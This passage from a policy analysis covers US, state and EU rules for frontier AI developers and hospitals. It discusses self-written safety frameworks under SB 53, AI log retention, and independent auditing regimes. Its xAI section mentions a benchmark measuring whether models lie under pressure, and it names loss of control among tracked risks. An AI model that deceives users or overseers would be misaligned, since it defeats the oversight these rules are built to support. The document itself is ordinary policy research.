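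Institutions also have to choose between minimum standards and uniform rules for their own members. Stanford University's 2023 guidance on coursework treats help from generative AI like help from another person, unless the instructor decides otherwise. Instructors may be stricter or more lenient, so the guidance is only a default. That is reasonable for essays, because a lenient instructor mostly affects the students in one class. There is good reason to set a legal minimum for AI developers, because a lenient developer can harm people who have never dealt with the company.

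### SB 53 and self-written rules

SB 53's main duties fall on developers above its $500 million revenue threshold that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), such a developer must do three things:

1. Write a framework on ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, its safeguards, its protection of model weights from theft, and its handling of models that only its own staff use.
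2. Publish the framework and review it at least once a year. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
3. Follow the framework, and summarize the resulting risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

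SB 53 leaves the content of a framework to the developer. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no minimum level of detail. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June federal draft kept SB 53's annual review and 30-day deadline.

Bullock's example of a thin framework is xAI's. xAI (2025) published a voluntary version in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. It allowed the company to release a model that was dishonest in less than half of the tests on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model disastrously pursues goals its developer did not intend.

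On December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework and declared that it complied with the law. The update left the wording of the MASK limit unchanged, so SB 53 made the limit enforceable but did not improve it.

xAI (2026) then replaced the framework in June:

| Topic | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
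| Dishonesty on MASK | Less than 1 in 2 | No number |
| Tests | Several named benchmarks | Unnamed benchmarks |
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | The same, plus harmful manipulation |

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own commitments, as SB 53 does, gives them a reason to make vague ones. Suppose xAI asked a model 1,000 restricted questions and it answered 60. Releasing that model would have violated xAI's December framework, and therefore SB 53. Under the June framework, xAI decides whether the risk is "acceptable", and the attorney general has no numerical limit to enforce.

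The June document gives no reason for dropping the limits. If dropping them was a material change, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification, and it may have done so elsewhere.

The new framework is stricter in other ways. In it, xAI commits to doing a full risk assessment at least once a year and to releasing models publicly only if the results are acceptable. The company took its risk categories from the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The EU seems to have influenced the new text more than California did.

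California's attorney general could argue that a framework which barely mentions a required topic does not comply, but no California agency can define how much detail is enough. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules on this under the RAISE Act. Bullock doubts that it could use that power as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department.

### From written promises to state standards

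Specific commitments make it easier to catch a company breaking them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. Before SB 53, a missing assessment would have been little more than an embarrassment, but now it can lead to a penalty if the attorney general proves the violation. Outsiders can tell when a company hasn't published an assessment, but they cannot easily check whether it follows its framework internally, which is the main argument for audits.

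Older laws can also apply to a company whose framework promises little. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a state investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued in November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general called the company a "public nuisance", a doctrine that does not depend on what a developer has promised. But such suits usually come after an incident, while a framework is supposed to prevent one.

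Three days after the suit, Governor Newsom proposed moving away from rules that companies write for themselves. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers. The proposal would also let California order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. In June, CSIS had found that mandatory shutdown provisions had lost support since Newsom vetoed a bill containing one in 2024, so opinion in Sacramento has shifted quickly.

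Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum standard, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably block the plan's requirement for independent verification. Developers would then keep more control over their own rules in California than the state wants.

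### What binds a hospital

No law like SB 53 requires hospitals to publish an AI framework and penalizes them for breaking it. The best-known national guidance came out in September 2025 from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Its seven elements include a governance structure for AI, checks for bias, continued monitoring of each tool, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems.

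The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. The Joint Commission could change that without legislation by adding the guidance's seven elements to its accreditation standards. Most hospitals would then have little choice but to follow them, because Medicare generally accepts Joint Commission accreditation as proof that a hospital meets federal conditions for payment.

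Hospitals must already follow other rules when they use AI. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. HIPAA limits what the hospital may do with patients' records. A 2024 federal civil rights rule required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from using such tools. If a doctor ignores obvious symptoms because the software gave no warning, the patient can sue for malpractice. But the hospital still decides how often to test the software, who reviews the results and when to switch it off.

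The hospital's own policy can matter in that malpractice case, because courts in many states let patients use internal policies as evidence of what careful treatment required. A hospital that promises monthly checks and skips them may be worse off than one that promises nothing, so hospital lawyers have the same reason to prefer vague language as lawyers at AI companies do.

### Defenses, contracts and city rules

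Texas gives companies a legal incentive to follow a recognized standard. Its AI law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026 and bans certain intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one named in the law from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

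This gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. It also gives NIST's voluntary framework a legal role that NIST did not design it for. The framework suggests ways to identify and manage risks but has no passing score, so a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means.

The Texas defense refers to the latest version of the NIST document, so federal officials can change its content without a vote by the Texas legislature. In July 2025 the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework that document builds on. Texas companies can rely on another recognized framework instead, which limits federal influence but makes the standard less uniform.

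Governments can also set conditions as customers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer can refuse and lose the sale, but one that accepts and sells the same model to everyone may end up giving all its customers a model that meets the government's conditions.

California's SB 53 gives federal contracts further power because it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with one. If a contract for a military model forbade a developer to disclose its risk assessments, SB 53 would not require the developer to publish them. A federal agency could exempt one company from part of a state law this way, without a preemption statute. The exception is narrow, since a contract that only made compliance inconvenient would not qualify.

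California's SB 53 displaces any city or county law adopted since January 1, 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot exceed the state's standard on this subject, although Governor Newsom wants Congress to let states exceed a federal minimum.

This difference can reasonably be defended. California replaced the local rules it displaced with state duties on the same subject, and few cities could afford specialists in biological weapons. The clause is also narrow, so a California city can still restrict its own police's use of facial recognition. Texas's HB 149 goes much further and displaces local rules on the use of AI systems in general, so Houston could not copy New York City's law on hiring tools even though Texas has no equivalent.

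### How much discretion to allow

Institutions often know things that legislators do not. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise. Governments can then learn from developers' disclosures before committing to a fixed rule.

Hospitals have a different kind of local knowledge because they can see how a tool performs on their own patients. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used sepsis warning tool on their hospital's patients. The tool missed 67 percent of those who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. A national approval based on the developer's figures would not have revealed this. The study supports letting hospitals reject or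 adjust a tool, but it equally supports requiring them to test it.

Institutions can also revise their rules faster than a legislature can. In December 2025, xAI's safeguard against cyberattacks was its models' general training to refuse criminal requests, because outside tests had found the models less capable than human professionals. By June 2026, its framework described frontier models as already able to give attackers meaningful help, and added filters and monitoring. A statute based on the December facts would have been out of date within six months.

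But the same freedom let xAI drop its numerical limits. Other companies have also weakened commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on promises to pause and to make its thresholds measurable. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its ratings are not neutral. It also credited Meta with publishing a more detailed framework, so self-interest does not push every company toward weaker rules at once.

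Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to expand SB 53's safeguards. The request may have served the company's own interests, since a developer that already pays for a precaution gains when its rivals must pay too. California also announced its investigation of the Hugging Face incident that month. Still, the request weakens the claim that companies always want as much discretion as possible.

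Uneven capacity is a more serious problem for hospitals. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44 percent had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money or in larger systems were more likely to test. If each hospital may decide whether to test, poorer hospitals will often use software that nobody has checked on patients like theirs. A legal duty to test would need funding or shared testing services, because a small rural hospital may have neither the staff nor enough patients to test alone.

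Developers have the money to test their models, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found substantial differences among their policies. Nvidia and Cohere, for instance, emphasize risks in particular fields rather than focusing only on catastrophes. Some of that variety is useful while nobody knows which tests work best. A law could preserve it by requiring each developer to state a measurable limit for every major risk but letting the developer choose the tests. The law would also have to prevent limits so loose that no developer could ever exceed them, either by setting a minimum standard or by letting a regulator reject them.

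## Rules on keeping logs of AI systems

A developer or hospital that commits to a measurable limit on its AI system needs logs, which are dated records of what the system did, to show whether it stayed within that limit. Logging rules are a useful test of how to divide authority because legislators can rank some parts of them by stringency, such as how long to keep a record, but not others, such as the file format.

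### What a log contains

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging from two international standards bodies, describes what an entry in a log can include: the time, the person or component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the content and a severity rating. An agent's log is more useful if it also shows the model version, each use of an outside tool and each human approval. A hospital agent that screens applicants for nursing jobs might produce entries like these, which are invented:

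| Time | Source | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Recruiting system | Input | Application 4821 |
| 09:14:05 | Agent, model version 3.2 | Tool call | Search of the nursing register |
| 09:14:06 | Nursing register | Tool result | No current license found |
| 09:14:09 | Agent, model version 3.2 | Output | Recommends rejection |
| 09:14:15 | Recruiter | Human approval | Approves rejection |

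Suppose the applicant does have a license and complains. The log shows that the mistake began with the register search, and that the recruiter approved the rejection six seconds after the recommendation, too quickly to have checked anything. Without these entries, the hospital might never learn what went wrong and could reject other qualified nurses in the same way.

A hospital that rents an AI agent may not have the agent's log, because the entries are usually on the vendor's servers. A logging rule therefore has to specify who must keep the records as well as for how long.

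### Existing duties

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has the most detailed rules. Its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor its daily operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says that an inference log, which records each time a model processes an input, can serve all three purposes.

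Article 12 prescribes exact log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

Article 19 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* describes the same requirement for deployers, the organizations that use the system.

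The Digital Omnibus delays all three articles. Under the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the articles apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products. A system on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an older hiring tool for years without any duty under the Act to keep its logs.

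California sets a longer period, but only for employment. Employers must keep employment records, including data from automated-decision systems, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules also cover tools that only help a person decide whom to recruit, hire or promote (Mayer Brown, 2025). An earlier draft would have applied to companies that sell such tools, but the final version does not, according to Littler's *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*. An employer whose vendor holds the log must therefore secure access to it by contract.

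The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires both developers and deployers of tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, lending and similar matters to keep records for at least three years. These must include records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as version identifiers and lists of software changes, but the law does not expressly require a log of every input and output. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, so the state will probably check few companies' records.

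Older record-keeping rules also apply to AI without mentioning it. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to record activity in systems that contain electronic patient data, and to keep required documentation for six years. The rule is unclear on whether the activity logs count as documentation. Federal securities rules require brokers to keep business communications for three years and many transaction records for six. An AI agent that opens patients' files or writes to a broker's clients creates records that fall under these rules.

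| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months |
| California employment rules | Employers | Employment records, including automated-decision data | 4 years |
| Colorado SB 189 | Developers and deployers | Records that show compliance | 3 years |
| HIPAA security rule | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | Required documentation | 6 years |
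| Federal securities rules | Brokers | Communications and transaction records | 3 or 6 years |

All of these duties concern uses of AI. The four measures that CSIS found recurring in rules for frontier developers are safety frameworks, publication of those frameworks, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and do not include logging.

### Why a floor suits periods and coverage

When minimum retention periods differ, American employers already keep records for the longest one. Federal rules on job discrimination require most employers to keep applications for one year, but employers in California keep them for four to meet the state's longer minimum.

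The extra storage is cheap. If an agent writes 10,000 entries of 5 kilobytes each a day, four years of logs come to about 73 gigabytes, which fit on an ordinary memory stick. Logs that contain images or long documents are larger. The ISO/IEC draft also warns that logging can slow a system down, but the slowdown comes from recording events and does not grow when a company keeps the logs for another year.

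How long logs should be kept depends partly on how long people have to complain. In California, someone who suspects job discrimination has three years to complain to the state, and then a year to sue after the state gives permission. A uniform federal period of six months would override California's four-year record-keeping requirement and let employers delete the evidence long before those deadlines, while a federal minimum of six months would leave the requirement in force.

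Coverage can also be ranked when one rule includes everything in another. A state law that binds both vendors and employers is stricter than one that binds only employers. But legislators have to compare retention periods and coverage separately. Colorado's three-year retention period is longer than the EU's six months, but a Colorado company might satisfy the law with a version history. The EU requires automatic logs of the system's operation. Neither law is stricter overall, so a federal floor should set separate minimums for the retention period and for what the records must cover.

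### Definitions, formats and access

Suppose one state defines an event as a user's request and another defines it as an action by the agent. If the agent uses five tools to answer a request, the company has one event to record in the first state and five in the second. It could record everything once, but if each state also requires its own file format, the company must write software to convert its logs for each state. These differences make nobody safer, and they slow down investigators comparing two companies' logs after an accident.

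The rules on brokers' records show the advantage of having one body set formats. From 1997, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could alter or erase. In 2022 it began to accept an audit trail of every change instead. Because Congress had barred states in 1996 from adding to the federal record-keeping requirements for brokers, one SEC amendment changed the rule nationwide. If 50 states had written their own format rules, brokers would have had to wait for every state to amend its rule.

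International standards may eventually supply common definitions for AI logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft and a European companion, EN 18229-1, was out for comment. Once the EU has formally adopted the European standard, companies that follow it should be able to presume that they comply with Article 12. The European version of the ISO/IEC standard is scheduled for publication on June 14, 2027. Even if it is published on time, companies will have less than six months to adapt before the EU's duties for hiring tools begin.

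The standards will not produce a single file format. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, explains that the ISO/IEC draft imposes no fixed schema and only offers a sample data structure. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a good reason for legislators not to write a detailed list of events into a statute. An agency could instead adopt something like the sample structure for exports. Companies could then store their logs however they liked but would give them to investigators in a common format.

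A single procedure for requesting logs would save money, but states would struggle to enforce their own laws if only a federal agency could use it. Companies also need to be able to find the logs they have kept. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

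### When privacy law sets a maximum

Keeping all logs for the longest required period breaks the law wherever another rule requires deleting them sooner. Let *L*ᵢ be the minimum retention period in jurisdiction *i* and *U*ᵢ the maximum. A single retention period *T* complies everywhere only if *L*ᵢ ≤ *T* ≤ *U*ᵢ for every *i*, which is possible only if the longest minimum is no longer than the shortest maximum.

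The GDPR forbids organizations to keep personal data longer than they need it but sets no fixed period, so national regulators suggest periods. France's regulator, the CNIL, recommends keeping activity logs from systems that handle personal data for six months to a year (CNIL, 2021). IAPP's *CNIL releases draft recommendation on retention of traceability data* mentions an exception for legal obligations. Mondaq reports that the CNIL has since applied the same range to logs of web-filtering software and wants a specific justification for keeping them longer. An organization can exceed these periods, but it may have to defend that choice to the regulator.

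The EU and Colorado resolve conflicts between retention and deletion rules differently. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while only a longer period can override Colorado's three-year minimum. State privacy laws generally let a company refuse a deletion request when another law requires it to keep the data, so a company that operates only in the United States seldom faces a direct conflict, though one that also operates in Europe can.

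### A hospital agent in California, Colorado and France

Colorado's SB 189 exempts most decisions by hospitals subject to HIPAA, but not hiring decisions. It also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. A diagnostic agent in Colorado would therefore usually face no three-year minimum.

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI hiring agent in California, Colorado and France. The agent comes on the market in January 2028, and the group rejects an applicant on January 10. According to L&E Global (2026), CNIL guidance lets employers keep a rejected applicant's CV for two years in a live database and for up to five years in intermediate storage, in case of a discrimination suit.

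| Rule | Keep at least until | Keep at most until |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2032 | No fixed date |
| Colorado | January 2031 | No fixed date |
| EU AI Act | July 2028 | Depends on data protection law |
| France, live database | No separate minimum | January 2030 |
| France, intermediate storage | No separate minimum | January 2033 |

If the group keeps all its records in its live database, no single retention period complies everywhere, because the longest minimum is four years and the shortest maximum is two. If it moves the records to a restricted archive after two years, the shortest maximum rises to five years, so the group can delete them all after four years and comply in all three places.

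The group could also separate records by country and delete the French ones sooner. That would not settle how long to keep the file of a nurse who applies through the Paris office for a job in Sacramento, because both French and Californian rules could apply to it. California's four-year duty would not by itself justify keeping the file in France, since only obligations under EU or member state law count as legal obligations under the GDPR. The group would have to rely on its need to defend itself against discrimination claims, which is the purpose of the French archive.

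Activity logs need separate treatment. If the group stored applications and staff sign-ins in one file, the CNIL's recommended maximum of one year for activity logs would conflict with California's four years, and an archive would not solve the problem. The group should split the data into three sets:

- The application, the agent's recommendation and the recruiter's approval stay in the live database for two years and in the archive for two more.
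- Records of which employees signed in and opened files last between six months and a year, which satisfies both the CNIL and the EU AI Act. California's rule is about data from hiring decisions and probably does not reach them.
- Version histories last at least three years for Colorado. They contain almost no personal data, so privacy law has little reason to limit them.

The CNIL also advises against copying the underlying data into a log. In line with this advice, the invented log above refers to application 4821 without reproducing it.

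Maximum retention periods also vary within the EU. The Belgian law firm Claeys & Engels argues that employers in Belgium can justify archiving relevant records for up to ten years, because some discrimination claims are based on criminal offences with long time limits.

### Which level should set each part

| Part of the rule | One national rule | National minimum | Division by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
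| Period and coverage | Congress sets both, and states may not add | Congress sets a minimum, and states may add | States decide for uses, Congress for model development |
| Definitions and formats | Federal | Federal, with state additions if the savings clause allows them | Split between use and development |
| Access to logs | Federal officials, and states if Congress allows | Federal and state officials | Whoever regulates the activity |

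The evidence favors a federal minimum over a uniform rule for retention periods and coverage. Employers already manage with different periods, and a short uniform period would mean losing logs that people need in court. The evidence does not show how long the federal minimum should be, but the time limits for filing lawsuits are a sensible guide.

One federal rule is better for definitions and formats. When state requirements conflict, a company cannot comply with all of them by following the stricter state, as with state rules on data breach letters. Dividing authority over logging by subject would work badly, because a single log entry can record both the version of a model and what the model did for a customer. Federal and state rules would then govern different parts of the same entry.

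Congress would also need to explicitly resolve conflicts between rules on retaining logs and rules on deleting them. A savings clause for "more stringent" state laws would not resolve them, because "more stringent" could mean keeping logs longer for safety or deleting them sooner for privacy.

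## Rules on auditing AI developers and systems

Logs record what an AI system did, but a company can keep them for years without anyone outside reading them. In an audit, an outsider examines a company's records, staff and systems and reports the findings.

### What an audit checks

An auditor can check whether a company obeyed the law, whether it followed its own safety framework, and whether its safeguards are good enough. For example, xAI once promised in its framework to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology questions. To check legal compliance, an auditor would verify that the company published the framework and reviewed it within the past year. To check compliance with the framework, the auditor would verify that the company ran the test before release and that the model stayed under the limit. To check adequacy, the auditor would assess whether 1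 in 20 is low enough and whether the questions measure the danger.

Judging whether a company's practices are adequate takes the most expertise, because the auditor needs a standard that the company did not write. Checking whether a company follows its own framework is easier, but a developer that promises only "acceptable" risk will almost certainly pass.

### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois's SB 315 is the only state frontier law that requires audits. It applies to large frontier developers, which hire and pay their own auditors. As Bullock notes, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". Auditors of frontier AI have barely begun to agree on such standards, while accountants have had decades to do so.

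The June draft of the Great American AI Act went further by creating licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations. Future of Privacy Forum explains that every large frontier developer would have had to hire one within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, to check whether it complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate.

The July FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, splits this work into a compliance audit and an assessment:

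| | Compliance audit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| License needed | No | Yes |
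| Access | Records, staff and systems, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking | The same, with security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other, and no fee that depends on the result | Proof of independence from the AI industry, with detailed rules to follow |

The largest developers would undergo both audits. A developer that had spent $9 billion on AI would need only the compliance audit, so nobody would have to judge whether its framework was any good. The June draft would have required that judgment. The July bill partly makes up for its absence by requiring a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

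The assessor's benchmark is weaker than it sounds, because a developer meets it if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the developer passes easily.

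Suppose a $1 million filter would halve that chance. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, but the developer could leave it out and still pass the test. A stricter test would require every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Both tests would be hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate *p*.

### After a bad report

Under the July bill, a developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it will do about the recommendations. The assessor then has seven days to decide whether the developer's response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the main findings and the assessor's opinion to the Under Secretary. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the assessor must file a supplemental report within seven days.

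Bullock objected that the June draft let a developer hire an auditor, open its files and then ignore the advice. The July text only partly closes that gap. A developer that refuses access or files a misleading response faces penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not explicitly require developers to carry out recommendations. Instead, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Bullock expects courts to be skeptical when an agency stretches a broad rulemaking power, so a clear statutory duty would be safer.

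Under the bill, an assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model.

Trahan's November revision addresses several of these weaknesses. It would guarantee evaluators' access, provide for the government to assign evaluators to developers, and allow corrective orders. These orders would let the government act on a bad report before the danger is imminent. Government assignment matters even more, because evaluators would have to please the government rather than the developer.

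Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a state system for licensing auditors, similar to the one in the June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The law that passed only directs a legislative commission, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, to study such a system.

### External evaluation in Europe

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the July 2025 code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. An American compliance audit, by contrast, could consist entirely of reviewing documents.

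The code lets a developer skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so a developer that chooses a lenient evaluator may still face another evaluation.

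Both the code and the FRONTIER Act depend on a supply of evaluators. The bill gives the largest developers up to a year to hire an assessor, starting when the Under Secretary first licenses an organization that can take on a client. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the duty would never take effect. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office that would do the licensing. The bill's bar on state audit rules would take effect immediately, so Illinois could lose its audits while the federal government was still staffing that office.

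### New York City's missing audits

The best evidence on a local audit mandate comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 80 of 200 male applicants and 60 of 200 female applicants, the rates are 40 and 30 percent. The women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. Courts and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it would risk a discrimination suit.

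In a 2024 study of the law by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and the city's rules narrow this to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters consider a score among other factors can decide on its own that the law does not apply, and it does not have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool. This discretion may also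 explain the good audit scores, since an employer with a bad ratio has an incentive to conclude that its tool is out of scope.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, probably because applicants seldom know that software has scored them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right office.

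The mandate failed partly because of how the city defined the covered tools and partly because the city barely looked for violations. More money would have helped with enforcement, but the agency would still have struggled to prove that a given employer was covered.

Frontier developers will find it harder to avoid audits by claiming that the rules do not cover them. Coverage depends on revenue, spending and computing power, and the FRONTIER Act would add a public register of large frontier developers, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to file. Anyone could then compare the register with the published audits. The computing threshold is the most likely loophole, because a company that reached the same capabilities with less computing power would not need an audit.

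### Auditors who need to please their clients

Bullock doubts that any state can run a good audit program for frontier AI. Under SB 315 the developer pays the auditor, so auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something goes wrong would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor that approves everything. An agency could prevent this with detailed rules on conflicts of interest and minimum standards, but SB 315 gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write them. Bullock considers the law's audit provisions well designed, but sees a problem in Illinois having a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to regulate out-of-state technology companies.

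The first half of this argument has strong support from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories reduced their pollution.

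Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect licensing to have a similar effect. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes the bill because licensed organizations would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licenses if their work failed in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also relies on competition among specialists, with the Commerce Department setting the criteria. But a client that picks its own assessor can choose one for leniency as well as skill.

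The threat of losing a license may not be enough to prevent that, because catastrophes that would expose a lenient assessor are rare. Suppose an assessor earns $3 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the account. A harsh report then costs the assessor $1.5 million in expected income in the first year alone. Suppose also that a lenient assessor has a 2 percent chance each year of being exposed by an accident, and that losing the license would cost it $30 million. The expected cost of leniency is $600,000 a year, so the assessor is better off financially being lenient.

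The July bill would also remove most of the legal liability on which Illinois relies. A licensed assessor would be immune from suits over a catastrophe unless clear and convincing evidence showed that the assessor's willful misconduct caused a victim's death or serious injury. Immunity may attract assessors to a risky new business, but it makes licensing more important as a check on their work.

Checking the assessors' work directly would help more. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, much like the repeated chimney measurements in Gujarat. This power and the November provision on assigning evaluators would cover two of the experiment's main reforms. The third, a fixed fee from a common fund, would be simple to add. AI assessments are harder to check by repetition than chimney measurements, though, because two competent assessors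 might honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

### What states can do about it

Gujarat's own pollution regulator took part in the experiment, so a subnational government can reform an audit market. Illinois could give an agency rulemaking power through an ordinary amendment to SB 315. A regulator needs little knowledge of AI to write rules that stop auditors from selling other services to their clients, or that make developers change auditors every few years. Bullock's point about capacity is much stronger for rules on adequacy, because the regulator has to know which tests reveal a dangerous model.

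New York has the opposite problem from Illinois. Its financial regulator can write some rules under the RAISE Act, but the act does not require audits. If the legislature added an audit requirement, the regulator could at least set conditions for auditors' independence, which is familiar work for an agency that supervises banks and insurers.

States could also share the cost by licensing auditors jointly. States already do something similar with accountants. Each issues its own licenses, but all use the same national examination, and an accountant licensed in one state can usually work in another without a second license. California, New York and Illinois could adopt one set of qualifications for AI auditors and pay for a common board with fees from developers. Virginia's study could supply a design. A joint board would probably move slowly, because three legislatures would have to agree,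 and keep agreeing as the technology changed.

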